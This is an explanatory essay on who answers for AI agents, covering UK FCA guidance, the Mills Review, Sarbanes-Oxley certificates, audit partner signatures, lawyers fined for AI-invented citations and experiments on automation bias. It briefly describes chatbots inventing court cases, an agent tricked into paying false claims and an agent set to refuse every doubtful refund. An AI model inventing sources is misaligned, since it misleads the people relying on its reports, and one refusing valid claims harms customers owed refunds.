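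People in the industry also complained that it is too much to hold managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand. According to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA considers it reasonable to expect a senior manager to have that understanding. This is fair if it means knowing what a system can do and what its limits are, but not if it means explaining why a model produced a particular answer, which nobody can do, including the people who built it.

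Firms disagreed about what guidance they wanted. The trade body TheCityUK asked in *FCA review into the long term impact of AI* for clarity on how the regime applies to particular uses. Some of its members liked the idea of non-binding worked examples, while others wanted the FCA to clarify only clearly defined problems that had been shown to exist.

### Approvers and observers

The FCA had meanwhile commissioned a report from Sheldon Mills on what AI would do to retail finance by 2030. The Mills Review, published on 6 July 2026, describes five levels of autonomy. Kirk, Toms and colleagues, in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, summarise them by the role that is left for a person:

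| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Operator | AI helps when a person asks |
| Collaborator | A person and the AI plan and act together |
| Consultant | AI leads and a person guides it |
| Approver | AI prepares the work and a person signs off on key steps |
| Observer | AI carries out approved actions and a person monitors it |

If the retailer's manager requires a colleague to look at refunds above £100, that colleague is an approver. For smaller refunds the staff are only observers.

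The Mills Review found that the Senior Managers Regime works well at the first three levels, and nobody who sent in evidence asked for a different model of accountability. It expected the regime to come under strain at the approver and observer levels. Models are opaque and their behaviour can drift after launch, so it may be hard to identify the manager who is really responsible, or for her to show that she had meaningful control and took reasonable steps. In the review's view, as CMS's *The Mills Review* explains, it also isn't enough for a firm to say that a person is still "in the loop". The firm has to be clear about what information that person gets and how it records her objections.

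Lawyers read the review's answer to this problem in two ways, and both are right because the review leaves the question to the FCA. Kirk and colleagues emphasise its suggestions that the FCA should explain more clearly what reasonable steps are, and that better tools for testing AI before and after launch would help managers prove they took them. CMS objects that the review leaves the gap open, and CMS doesn't expect the coming reforms of the regime to close it.

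Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes a bill, which was in the House of Lords in July, that would remove the more prescriptive requirements of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime from statute. That might make the regime cheaper to run and easier for regulators to adapt, but it wouldn't specify how much evidence a manager needs about an agent.

### The FCA's guidance of October and November 2026

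The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good practice and of areas for improvement. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) says the document covers consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, and predicts closer supervision. Other lawyers also expect penalties. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that the FCA had found failings at more than 200 firms.

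In November the FCA addressed agents specifically in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is aimed at technology companies and social media platforms as well as banks. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that responsibility stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers even if somebody else built the system. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and what controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress.

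Some of the new advice is for customers who use their own agents. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that they can approve each transaction or let the agent act within limits they have set. The retailer's manager faces the same choice between action approval and deployment approval, but a customer has no compliance department and is risking her own savings. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA also insisted that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

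The FCA met the Committee's deadline but answered only part of its question. A senior manager now knows that she can't blame the supplier, and she has a list of things to understand. She still doesn't know what level of assurance she needs, which the Committee had asked about. Suppose she knows that an agent settles card disputes below £100 by itself, that it will sometimes pay the wrong person, and that a daily limit caps the loss. She then understands its autonomy, risks and controls, but not whether a 1% error rate is acceptable or whether 500 test conversations are enough to estimate it. Rundle (2026), in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, likewise complained that the October guidance explains little about what the regulator expects.

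No single error rate would suit every use, because a rate that is tolerable for £20 refunds would be far too high for mortgage decisions. But the FCA could publish worked examples like the one with the 5% failure rate and say which managers would pass. Until it does so or brings an enforcement case, a cautious manager will probably collect as many documents as she can, whether or not they make the agent safer.

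### A nominated individual for self-driving cars

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a nominated individual answerable for the safety information that a company gives about its self-driving car. A company seeking approval must satisfy the government that the car is safe enough, and it must keep supplying safety information once the car is on the road. If the company gives false information or withholds something relevant to safety, both the company and the individual can be guilty of a crime. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is badly injured as a result. A person who took proper care to prevent the falsehood has a defence.

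The nominated individual can go to prison if the company didn't tell the truth about what it knew, which she was able to check. She doesn't guarantee that the car will never crash. The Act also protects the person in the driving seat, who can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while it is driving itself. They become responsible again if the car signals for them to take over and gives them enough time. These two rules move responsibility away from the nearest human and towards the people who know most about the machine, which is roughly what Elish wanted for pilots.

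The scheme is mostly untested. The government has been aiming to have it fully running in the second half of 2027, so no one yet knows how courts will treat a nominated individual who unknowingly passes on a false report.

### Voluntary frameworks and the developers' own rules

Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It doesn't call for a signed certificate. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and autonomy before launch, and divide responsibility among those who set its goals, those who build it, those who keep it secure and those who use it. It also recommends that contracts specify what outside suppliers are responsible for. The framework sensibly suggests auditing human approvals as well. If an audit found that a reviewer had approved 3,000 refunds in a row, spending two seconds on each, the company would know that this control wasn't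 working.

The companies that develop the most capable models set their own rules about who may release one. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework assigned the decision to a governance body and didn't name a post.

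Of these, Anthropic's arrangement most resembles a personal sign-off, because outsiders can tell which two people approved a model. But any sanction against them would come from within the company. Under SB 53 the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, though not the officer who approved the release. All of these people approve a model for general use, without knowing that a retailer will connect it to a payment system, so their approval can't replace the manager's.

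### Calls to make executives personally liable

Some people want the law to hold executives personally responsible. Tsetis (2026), in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues that AI leaders can make billions from decisions that endanger everyone else while risking nothing of their own. Tsetis cofounded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and says that personal legal responsibility for their safety was worth the lost sleep because fear of liability made the company's leaders worry about what wasn't on their testing checklist.

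Food and supplement executives in the United States face an unusually strict rule. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a national supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 because rats had got into a Baltimore warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning, but the government only had to prove that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem, not that he intended any violation. An executive who was powerless to do so would have had a defence.

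Tsetis asks for less than that. The proposal would spare executives who release a system that fails despite their care, because no one can guarantee that an AI system is safe. It would punish those who knowingly release a system with serious risks, underfund their safety teams, ignore the teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. Tsetis leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. In late September 2026, the heads of several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House that promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, but Tsetis points out that it is voluntary.

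Tsetis's investments, disclosed in the article, include Anthropic and xAI. In one way this makes the argument more credible, since the rule would threaten the leaders of companies that Tsetis partly owns. But Tsetis also expects liability to build trust and so help sell products, as it did for supplements. A strict rule might also favor large companies that can pay for lawyers and safety teams over their smaller competitors.

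A penalty for knowingly releasing a dangerous system largely avoids the problem of foresight, because it applies only when somebody had already seen the danger. But it also rewards ignorance. Suppose one chief executive releases an agent after her safety team warns her that it sometimes leaks customers' addresses, while another never pays for the test that would have found the same fault. The penalty would apply only to the first. Tsetis tries to cover the second as well by including underfunded safety teams, but a court would then have to decide how much safety work is enough, a question the FCA has also left open for senior managers.

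Opponents can also cite evidence given to the Treasury Committee that fear of personal liability may keep firms from adopting useful tools. The people who make this argument have interests too. Trade bodies represent the firms, and most published criticism of the UK's guidance comes from law firms that advise senior managers and sell help with unclear rules. They may still be right, because turning down a useful tool can also harm customers.

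In the case of the refund agent, a rule like the one Tsetis wants would mostly not apply to the retailer's manager, because she knew of no serious danger and didn't set the budget for testing the model. It would apply to the head of the supplier if the supplier had known that the agent could be tricked into paying false claims and had kept quiet about it.

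## What happened when executives, auditors and lawyers had to sign

Since July 2002, American executives have faced something like the liability Tsetis wants. That month Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The Act makes the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company sign for its financial reports. Other rules have since required auditors to sign audits personally, and lawyers have signed their court filings for much longer, so there is some evidence on whether signing changes what people do.

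### Executives who certify the accounts

The Act created two certificates. Under section 302, both officers state every quarter that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the controls behind it. Under section 906, they certify that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who signs a section 906 certificate knowing that it is false faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if she does so wilfully, according to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1350*.

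A month before the Act passed, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their earnings figures by 5:30 p.m. on 14 August 2002. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) treated this order as a natural experiment. If the certificates gave investors new information, shares in a company should have risen around the day its executives signed, and shares in companies that missed the deadline should have fallen the day after. They found no reaction in either group. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that investors had already worked out which companies were good and which were bad.

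Chang and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, found that shares in companies that certified under the same order did better than expected, on average. Results like these can depend on which companies and days the researchers choose. They also measure what investors learned, not what executives did. A finance chief might have spent July checking the figures more carefully without anyone outside the company noticing.

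HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama, was one of the companies that met the deadline. The SEC later alleged that the accounts HealthSouth's executives swore to had overstated the previous year's earnings by at least 4,700%. It also alleged that senior officers had been worried enough about the oath to raise the fraud with the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, and that he had agreed to stop insisting on inflated earnings in future. If that is right, having to sign made the officers reconsider the fraud but did not stop them from signing.

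Scrushy became the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act for signing a false certificate. Since the offence requires knowledge, prosecutors had to prove that he knew about the fraud of about $2.7 billion. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, and they testified that he knew. His lawyers said that the finance chiefs had hidden the fraud from him and were lying to get shorter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count. He later went to prison over an unrelated bribery case. Weston Smith, the finance chief who had signed alongside him, was sentenced to 27 months in prison. Four years after the acquittal, a judge in a shareholders' lawsuit, where the standard of proof is lower, held Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

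Criminal charges over false certificates have been rare since then, and prosecutors have mostly relied on older fraud laws. The SEC has an easier task because it sues in civil court. In 2016 a federal appeals court confirmed in *SEC v. Jensen* that the agency can sue executives who certify false reports. The court also held that the SEC can make a chief executive or finance chief give back bonuses when misconduct at the company leads it to correct its accounts, even if somebody else committed the misconduct without the executive's knowledge.

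The acquittal doesn't show that the certificates failed to deter others, since an executive who was frightened into keeping honest books would never appear in a court record. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, studied companies' conduct more directly, using American companies' accounts from 1987 to 2005. They separated two ways of improving a profit figure. A company can adjust its bookkeeping, for instance by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or it can change the business itself, by cutting research or offering discounts to bring next year's sales forward. Manipulation through bookkeeping rose until 2002 and then fell, while manipulation through business decisions had been falling and then rose.

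The shift makes sense if executives were avoiding what they could go to prison for. An aggressive estimate might make a certified report false, but a foolish cut in research would not, as long as the report recorded it honestly. This was a before-and-after comparison, though, and a lot else changed in 2002. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors, and the scandals had made people more suspicious of bookkeeping, so nobody can say how much of the shift was due to the signatures.

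Finance chiefs sign for accounts that their boss wants to look good. *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2011) compared companies that the SEC had disciplined for manipulating their accounts with similar companies that it had not. Finance chiefs at the manipulating companies stood to gain no more from a higher share price than those at the other companies, and they faced heavy penalties when the SEC caught them. Chief executives at the manipulating companies had more to gain than their counterparts, and more power within the company. The paper concludes that the finance chiefs mostly gave in to pressure.

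The sample contains only manipulators who were caught, and many of the cases predate Sarbanes-Oxley. Still, if some finance chiefs sign false accounts because the chief executive insists, the customer-service manager with the refund agent is unlikely to be better at resisting pressure to meet a launch date. Finance chiefs are among the most senior people in a company, and they usually have professional qualifications and a good chance of finding another job.

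A signature may tell outsiders more when people are free to withhold it. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose executives certified voluntarily were less likely to inflate their income. Honest companies had less to fear from signing, so this doesn't show that signing made them honest, but investors could still learn something from who signed. They lose that information once the law requires everyone to sign, and the requirement is then justified only if it changes behaviour.

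### Audit partners

An outside accounting firm audits a public company's accounts, and one partner leads the work. In many countries, the audit report long carried only the firm's name. Some regulators then made the partner sign personally, or at least made the firm name her, hoping this would make her more careful. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) tests that idea in the United Kingdom, *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) in the Netherlands, and *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) in the United States.

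| Study | Sample and comparison | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcello and Li | UK companies just before and after partners had to sign, with matched companies in the US and other European countries | Better audits and higher fees | The rule arrived in 2009, during the financial crisis |
| Blay and colleagues | Dutch companies before and after partners had to sign, and UK companies | No substantial change | The measures could miss a modest improvement |
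| Cunningham and colleagues | US companies in the year before and the year after firms had to name partners, with two control groups | No significant effect on eight of nine measures of quality | It covers only the first year |

Nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly, so all three studies rely on signs of it in the accounts. A common sign is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that hasn't yet turned into cash, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for. If they are much larger than at similar companies, someone may be manipulating the profit and the auditor may be letting it pass. According to *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, abnormal accruals in the UK fell after partners began to sign, and fewer companies only just met an earnings target.

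The American study shows why the comparison group matters. From 31 January 2017, accounting firms had to name the audit partner on a form filed with the regulator. Cunningham and colleagues first compared companies with themselves a year earlier and found that several measures of quality had improved. Another team had concluded from a similar comparison that the rule was working. Cunningham and colleagues then added companies that had already been naming their audit partner at shareholders' meetings, where the new rule should have made little difference. Those companies' audits changed in much the same way, as did the audits of companies whose reports came out just before the rule took effect. Something other than the rule probably caused the changes.

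Only one of the nine measures responded, which was how quickly companies recognised bad news in their profits compared with good news. If the measures are independent, there is about a 37% chance that at least one of the nine would look significant at the usual 5% threshold by luck alone. On the other eight, the study rules out only effects larger than about a third of a standard deviation, so there could still be a small effect.

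The results may differ because American partners don't sign the report. Accounting firms successfully opposed a personal signature, partly because they feared lawsuits, and the regulator settled for naming the partner on a separate form that can arrive up to 35 days later. Steven Harris, a member of the regulator's board, called this a compromise and said that signing would have done more for a partner's sense of responsibility. American partners also faced private lawsuits and sanctions from the regulator already, so publishing their names may have added little. British partners had less to fear before 2009 because the UK doesn't allow class actions.

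The Dutch result makes both explanations less convincing. The Netherlands had no tradition of partners signing, and audits there didn't noticeably change when they had to. That leaves the timing of the British rule as a serious rival explanation. Partners who signed their first reports in 2009 had just watched several banks fail soon after clean audits, and might have become stricter whether they signed or not. Comparing British companies with matched companies abroad partly controls for the crisis, but it didn't affect every country's auditors equally. The three studies give only weak evidence that a partner's signature improves audits.

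The evidence on cost is a little more consistent. Carcello and Li found significantly higher fees in the UK. American fees rose by about 4% relative to fees at companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to the other control group. Partners may have charged more because they did more work, or because they wanted more money for the same work at greater personal risk, and the client can't easily tell which.

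Naming one person may also change what her colleagues do. In an audit firm, a second partner often reviews the first one's work, and has good reason to do it properly if a bad audit damages everyone's reputation. *What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market* argues that this reason weakens once the public attaches the audit to a single name, so the overall effect on quality is uncertain. *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, by Deng, Kim and Ye, suggests that a firm may deliberately assign partners to the wrong clients if it fears they will build a public record and leave. Both findings come from models rather than observations, but the first fits the refund agent well. If only the manager's name is on the form, the contractor and the legal department may check their own parts less carefully.

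### Bankers under the Senior Managers Regime

The main evaluation of the UK's Senior Managers Regime came from one of the regulators that run it. In December 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority reported that about 95% of the firms it had surveyed thought the regime was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved. These firms were banks and insurers telling their supervisor what they thought of its rules, so they may have answered favourably. Even if they were sincere, the survey collected opinions about conduct and didn't measure whether customers suffered less.

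The regime's effect would be hard to measure properly. It applied to all banks at once in 2016, so there was no group of similar British banks without it. Researchers could compare complaints or losses before and after, but interest rates, technology and other rules changed over the same years.

Penalties don't settle the matter either, because regulators have published very few. The best known from the early years was against Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who paid £642,430 in 2018 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a colleague. The fine over TSB's failed IT system came five years later. There may be so few penalties because senior managers became careful, or because regulators found it too hard to prove that somebody hadn't taken reasonable steps.

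The evidence on the regime's annual fitness certificates for staff below the top level is more critical. When the Treasury asked about reforms in 2025, most of the 58 respondents who gave a view wanted these certificates taken out of statute. Large firms were carrying out thousands of individual assessments a year. Several respondents said the certificate had become "a formality" that added little to what they already recorded, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). A small minority thought it supported a sense of personal responsibility among more junior staff.

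These answers are self-reported too, and many came from firms that would save money if the certificates were abolished. But a manager who signs the same statement about two hundred people every year quite plausibly stops thinking about each one. The same could easily happen at a company with two hundred agents and an annual renewal form.

The government accepted the criticism in April 2026. It plans to remove the certificates, which produce the most signatures, from statute and let the regulators design something lighter. Together they aim to halve the regime's overall burden. Some changes needed no new law. Katten's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026) reports that the FCA has stopped requiring separate certificates for overlapping roles, which the FCA expects to reduce the number of certified roles by about 15%. The few senior managers who answer for what happens in their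 areas will still have a duty to take reasonable steps.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have the easiest job of these signers. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her legal claims. She can look up a cited case in a minute or two. People who represent themselves also have to sign.

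In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined them $5,000. The case was famous, but others followed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of such cases. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

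The database's total of 2,334 overstates the number of punished lawyers, because it includes warnings and some cases in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, and most of the people in it were representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October, of which 587 involved a lawyer. The database recorded a professional sanction in 116 of those 587. Where there was an amount of money, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though these figures mix fines with orders to pay the other side's legal fees. In the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classes 18 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving lawyers.

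Courts can impose much harsher penalties than the median. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases, though she had also committed other violations (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026). Feldman's *After the Hallucination* (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that concealment, delay and blaming others after the error was found often affected the severity of the consequences. Much of the punishment is therefore for failing to give an honest account afterwards, which is closer to accountability in the strict sense than to a penalty for the mistake.

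Judges also consider whether the signer had a fair chance to check. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities, but fined only two of them. The third was local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for the errors anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The retailer's manager, who also had little time, might hope for similar treatment, but a company has no duty to be as fair as a court when it disciplines an employee.

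Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that the courts' response has failed to meaningfully deter the trend, but also complains that there is hardly any data, and it is difficult to maintain both. By Vaquill's count, American database entries involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, almost fifteen times as many. This rise doesn't show whether sanctions deter, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents lawyers filed. If they filed fifteen times as many in 2025, each document was about as likely as before to end up in the database. If they filed thirty times as many, the risk per document halved, and lawyers had become more careful.

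Surveys don't fill the gap. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites one in which the share of law firms' summer associates who used AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year. That survey counts people rather than filings, and someone who asked a chatbot one question last summer may now draft every brief with it. The chance of getting caught has probably changed too, because judges and opposing lawyers now look for invented cases. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) notes that the only visible incidents are those in which someone got caught and the court reported it.

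The same caution applies to crediting sanctions for the recent fall in numbers. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools, which would reduce the number of invented cases filed even by lawyers who never check anything.

Several hundred American lawyers have signed filings with errors that a short search would have found, even though they were risking their money and sometimes their licences. This shows that professionals don't always check what they sign, even when they are able to and can be punished for not doing so.

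Checking a random sample of court filings would show how often signed documents contain invented cases, and whether lawyers' filings contain fewer than those of people representing themselves. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did a similar check on science, examining 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented references. Because the check covered all the papers, including those nobody had complained about, it can give a rate.

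Florida also offers a good opportunity to test the effect of a signature. In late May 2026 its Supreme Court amended the state's rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, by contrast, considered a special certificate for AI and rejected it. Researchers could compare filings from before and after Florida's change, both there and in a few similar states. This would work much like the American audit study, but with a far better measure of quality, because there is a definite answer to whether a cited case exists.

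### How much carries over to AI agents

All of these people can inspect what they sign. The finance chief can ask to see the contract behind a large sale, the audit partner can send someone to count the stock, and the lawyer can open the case. The work they sign for is already finished, whereas the refund agent makes its decisions after someone signs. If signatures have had small or uncertain effects on work that people can inspect, there is little reason to expect a signature to make an agent's future decisions more accurate.

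A first signature could still do more for the manager than an additional one did for an American audit partner. Executives, auditors and lawyers already had a lot to lose before anyone asked them for another signature, so the new one may have changed little. The manager has no licence or regulator, and perhaps nobody had told her before the form arrived that she was responsible for the agent. Signing would presumably help by making her ask about things she can check that week.

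Scrushy's defence would be much stronger for someone who signs for an agent. He had to persuade a jury that five finance chiefs had deceived him. If the manager certifies that the agent will pay only valid claims and it then pays four hundred invalid ones, she can say she didn't know it would, and everyone will believe her because nobody could have known. A penalty for knowingly false statements is therefore almost useless when the statement is about how the agent will behave. It works better for a statement that is already true or false when it is signed, like the one Florida wants from lawyers or the manager's claim about the £200 cap.

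She might also do what companies apparently did after 2002 and improve what she signs for at the expense of something else. If her form covers only wrong payments, the easiest way to protect herself is to have the agent refuse every doubtful claim. The company would lose less money and her attestation would stay true, but some customers who had returned their parcels would not get their refunds.

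## Experiments on whether accountable people check machines more carefully

Studies of executives and auditors can't easily separate the effect of a signature from other changes in the same year. In a laboratory, researchers can choose at random who signs or who must explain themselves afterwards, and plant errors to see who catches them.

### Signing at the top of the form

The best-known experiments on signatures turned out to rest on false data. In *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2012), Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people cheat less on a form if they sign a declaration of honesty before filling it in rather than after. In one study, 101 students had five minutes to solve 20 number puzzles for $1 each. They scored themselves and threw their worksheets away, not knowing that a code on each one let the researchers check the score. They then entered their earnings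 and travel costs on a mock tax form. Of those who signed at the bottom, 79% overstated their score, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top.

In another study, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage. Those who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 2,400 more miles per car than those who signed at the bottom, supposedly because they were less tempted to understate it. Governments took an interest, and one local government spent six months and $15,000 of staff time trying to move a signature box.

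*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies, with 5,794 people in total, on whether signing a form at the top rather than the bottom makes people more honest. All five original authors joined the last study, in which 1,235 people did the puzzles and filled in the tax form. Signing at the top had reduced overstatement by about one standard deviation in 2012, but this time the difference was 0.04 of a standard deviation, which is indistinguishable from zero.

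The group also posted the original data, and in 2021 Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance figures. As many cars had supposedly been driven 40,000 miles as 1,000, and none had been driven more than 50,000. People usually round large numbers when they write them down, but the new readings were not rounded. Half of the customer records were near copies of the other half, in a different font. The journal retracted the paper that September. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2023) later reported in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* that someone had also moved participants between groups in the puzzle study, and that the suspicious rows showed a huge effect.

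This evidence is about where people sign. As Kristal and colleagues point out, it doesn't settle whether signing is better than not signing, although in their dice-rolling study people who signed at the bottom were no more honest than people who signed nothing. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that compared oaths with no oath. The 21,506 British and American participants played an online game where they could evade tax. Ten of the 21 oaths raised tax compliance by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no significant effect. So a declaration can make people somewhat more honest, depending on its wording.

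These participants knew the truth and chose whether to tell it, usually for a few dollars and with no punishment for lying. The manager who signs for the refund agent could lose her job, and when she leaves something out about the agent, it is mostly because she doesn't know it. An oath might stop her from claiming that the team ran tests it never ran, but it won't help her notice that the tests were too easy.

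### When having to explain a decision improves it

Psychologists have studied accountability mainly by telling some participants that they will have to justify their judgements to someone afterwards. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this work in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that people think harder and more critically about their own reasoning when they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to justify themselves, and when they don't know what the questioner thinks. It also helps if the questioner is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their answers.

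Under other conditions, accountability may do nothing or make judgement worse. People who know what the interviewer thinks tend to move towards that opinion, and people who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they did. Trying harder doesn't help people who lack the training to solve the problem, and it can lead them to give weight to irrelevant details they would otherwise have ignored.

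The manager's situation is close to the bad case. By Wednesday the company had bought the agent and set the launch for Monday, and everyone she would answer to knew which decision they wanted. Before choosing a supplier, the company could have told her that she would have to explain her decision, and it could have asked someone with no stake in the launch to question her. But Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, doubts that people at work often face an audience whose views they don't know, since they usually answer to a boss. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, warn that people sometimes make worse decisions when they anticipate a third party's preferences. For example, the manager might rely on a famous supplier's test report instead of a better test of her own because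 the report is easier to defend.

What the signer has to answer for also matters. Under process accountability, she has to explain how she reached her decision, for instance by telling the finance director which tests she chose and why she thought they were enough. Under outcome accountability, she loses part of her bonus if the agent makes a wrong payment, however well she tested it.

Process accountability worked better in the early experiments. It means judging people by their reasoning rather than their results. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) that it made people less likely to keep spending money on a failing product. A likely reason is that they could admit the facts had changed, whereas people judged by results try to rescue a bad decision.

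In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, by contrast, forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their method, and their lead grew over time. Those held accountable for their method were better at sharing useful knowledge.

The two findings may be compatible. A forecaster makes many predictions and soon learns how each turned out, so her score is a fair guide to her skill and helps her improve. Someone who approves one agent sees one outcome, which depends heavily on luck. Suppose 5% of agents cause serious trouble after a careful review and 10% after a careless one. A company would need to see more than 400 approvals by careful signers, and as many by careless ones, to have a good chance of telling the groups apart by outcomes alone. For a manager who approves two or three agents a year, questions about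 her process are a much better guide to how carefully she checks than outcomes are.

### The simulated flights

Researchers who study automation bias distinguish two errors. In an omission error, someone fails to notice a problem because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, someone follows the machine's advice even though better information contradicts it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both among 80 students who flew a simple simulator for eight trials of just over eight minutes each. Each student kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

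The aid gave no instruction for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for students who flew without one. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Almost a quarter of them followed it all six times. Students guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they weren't following it because they overrated it.

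Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68 for students without it. A company can therefore benefit from automation on average even as its staff get worse at catching the automation's failures.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested whether accountability helps, in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). They used the same kind of simulated flight, with an aid that sometimes failed to report an event and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. They told four groups of students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. The first group had to justify its overall performance, the second the accuracy of its decisions, the third its speed and the fourth how well it tracked the target, while a fifth group did not have to justify anything.

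Students who were held accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed the automated aid's wrong advice less often. Accountability for speed or tracking didn't produce the same improvement. The researchers attributed the missed events to lapses in attention. They thought students followed wrong advice partly because they didn't take in the other information and partly because they believed the aid's judgement was better than their own.

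This is the most direct evidence that accountability can make people check a machine, and it shows that the effect depends heavily on what they expect to be asked about. If the retailer's manager has to explain every day of delay but nobody will ask about her tests, she is in the same position as the students who were held accountable for speed.

Accountability may affect professionals less than students. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights with similar traps. Telling the pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference, though the sample was small. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check it more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to say so. Pilots are also already responsible for passengers' lives and could lose their licences, so an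 interview with a researcher may add little pressure. Similarly, publishing the names of American audit partners may have added little to the risks they already faced.

When the pilots later described their decisions, they also tended to remember warning signs that had never appeared. After an accident, a signer might likewise sincerely remember checking a limit that she never looked at, which is a reason to have her record her checks as she makes them.

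Adding a second signer may not help much either. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), the same research group found that two-person crews missed as many events and followed as much wrong advice as people working alone. Training people about automation bias made them follow wrong advice less often but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

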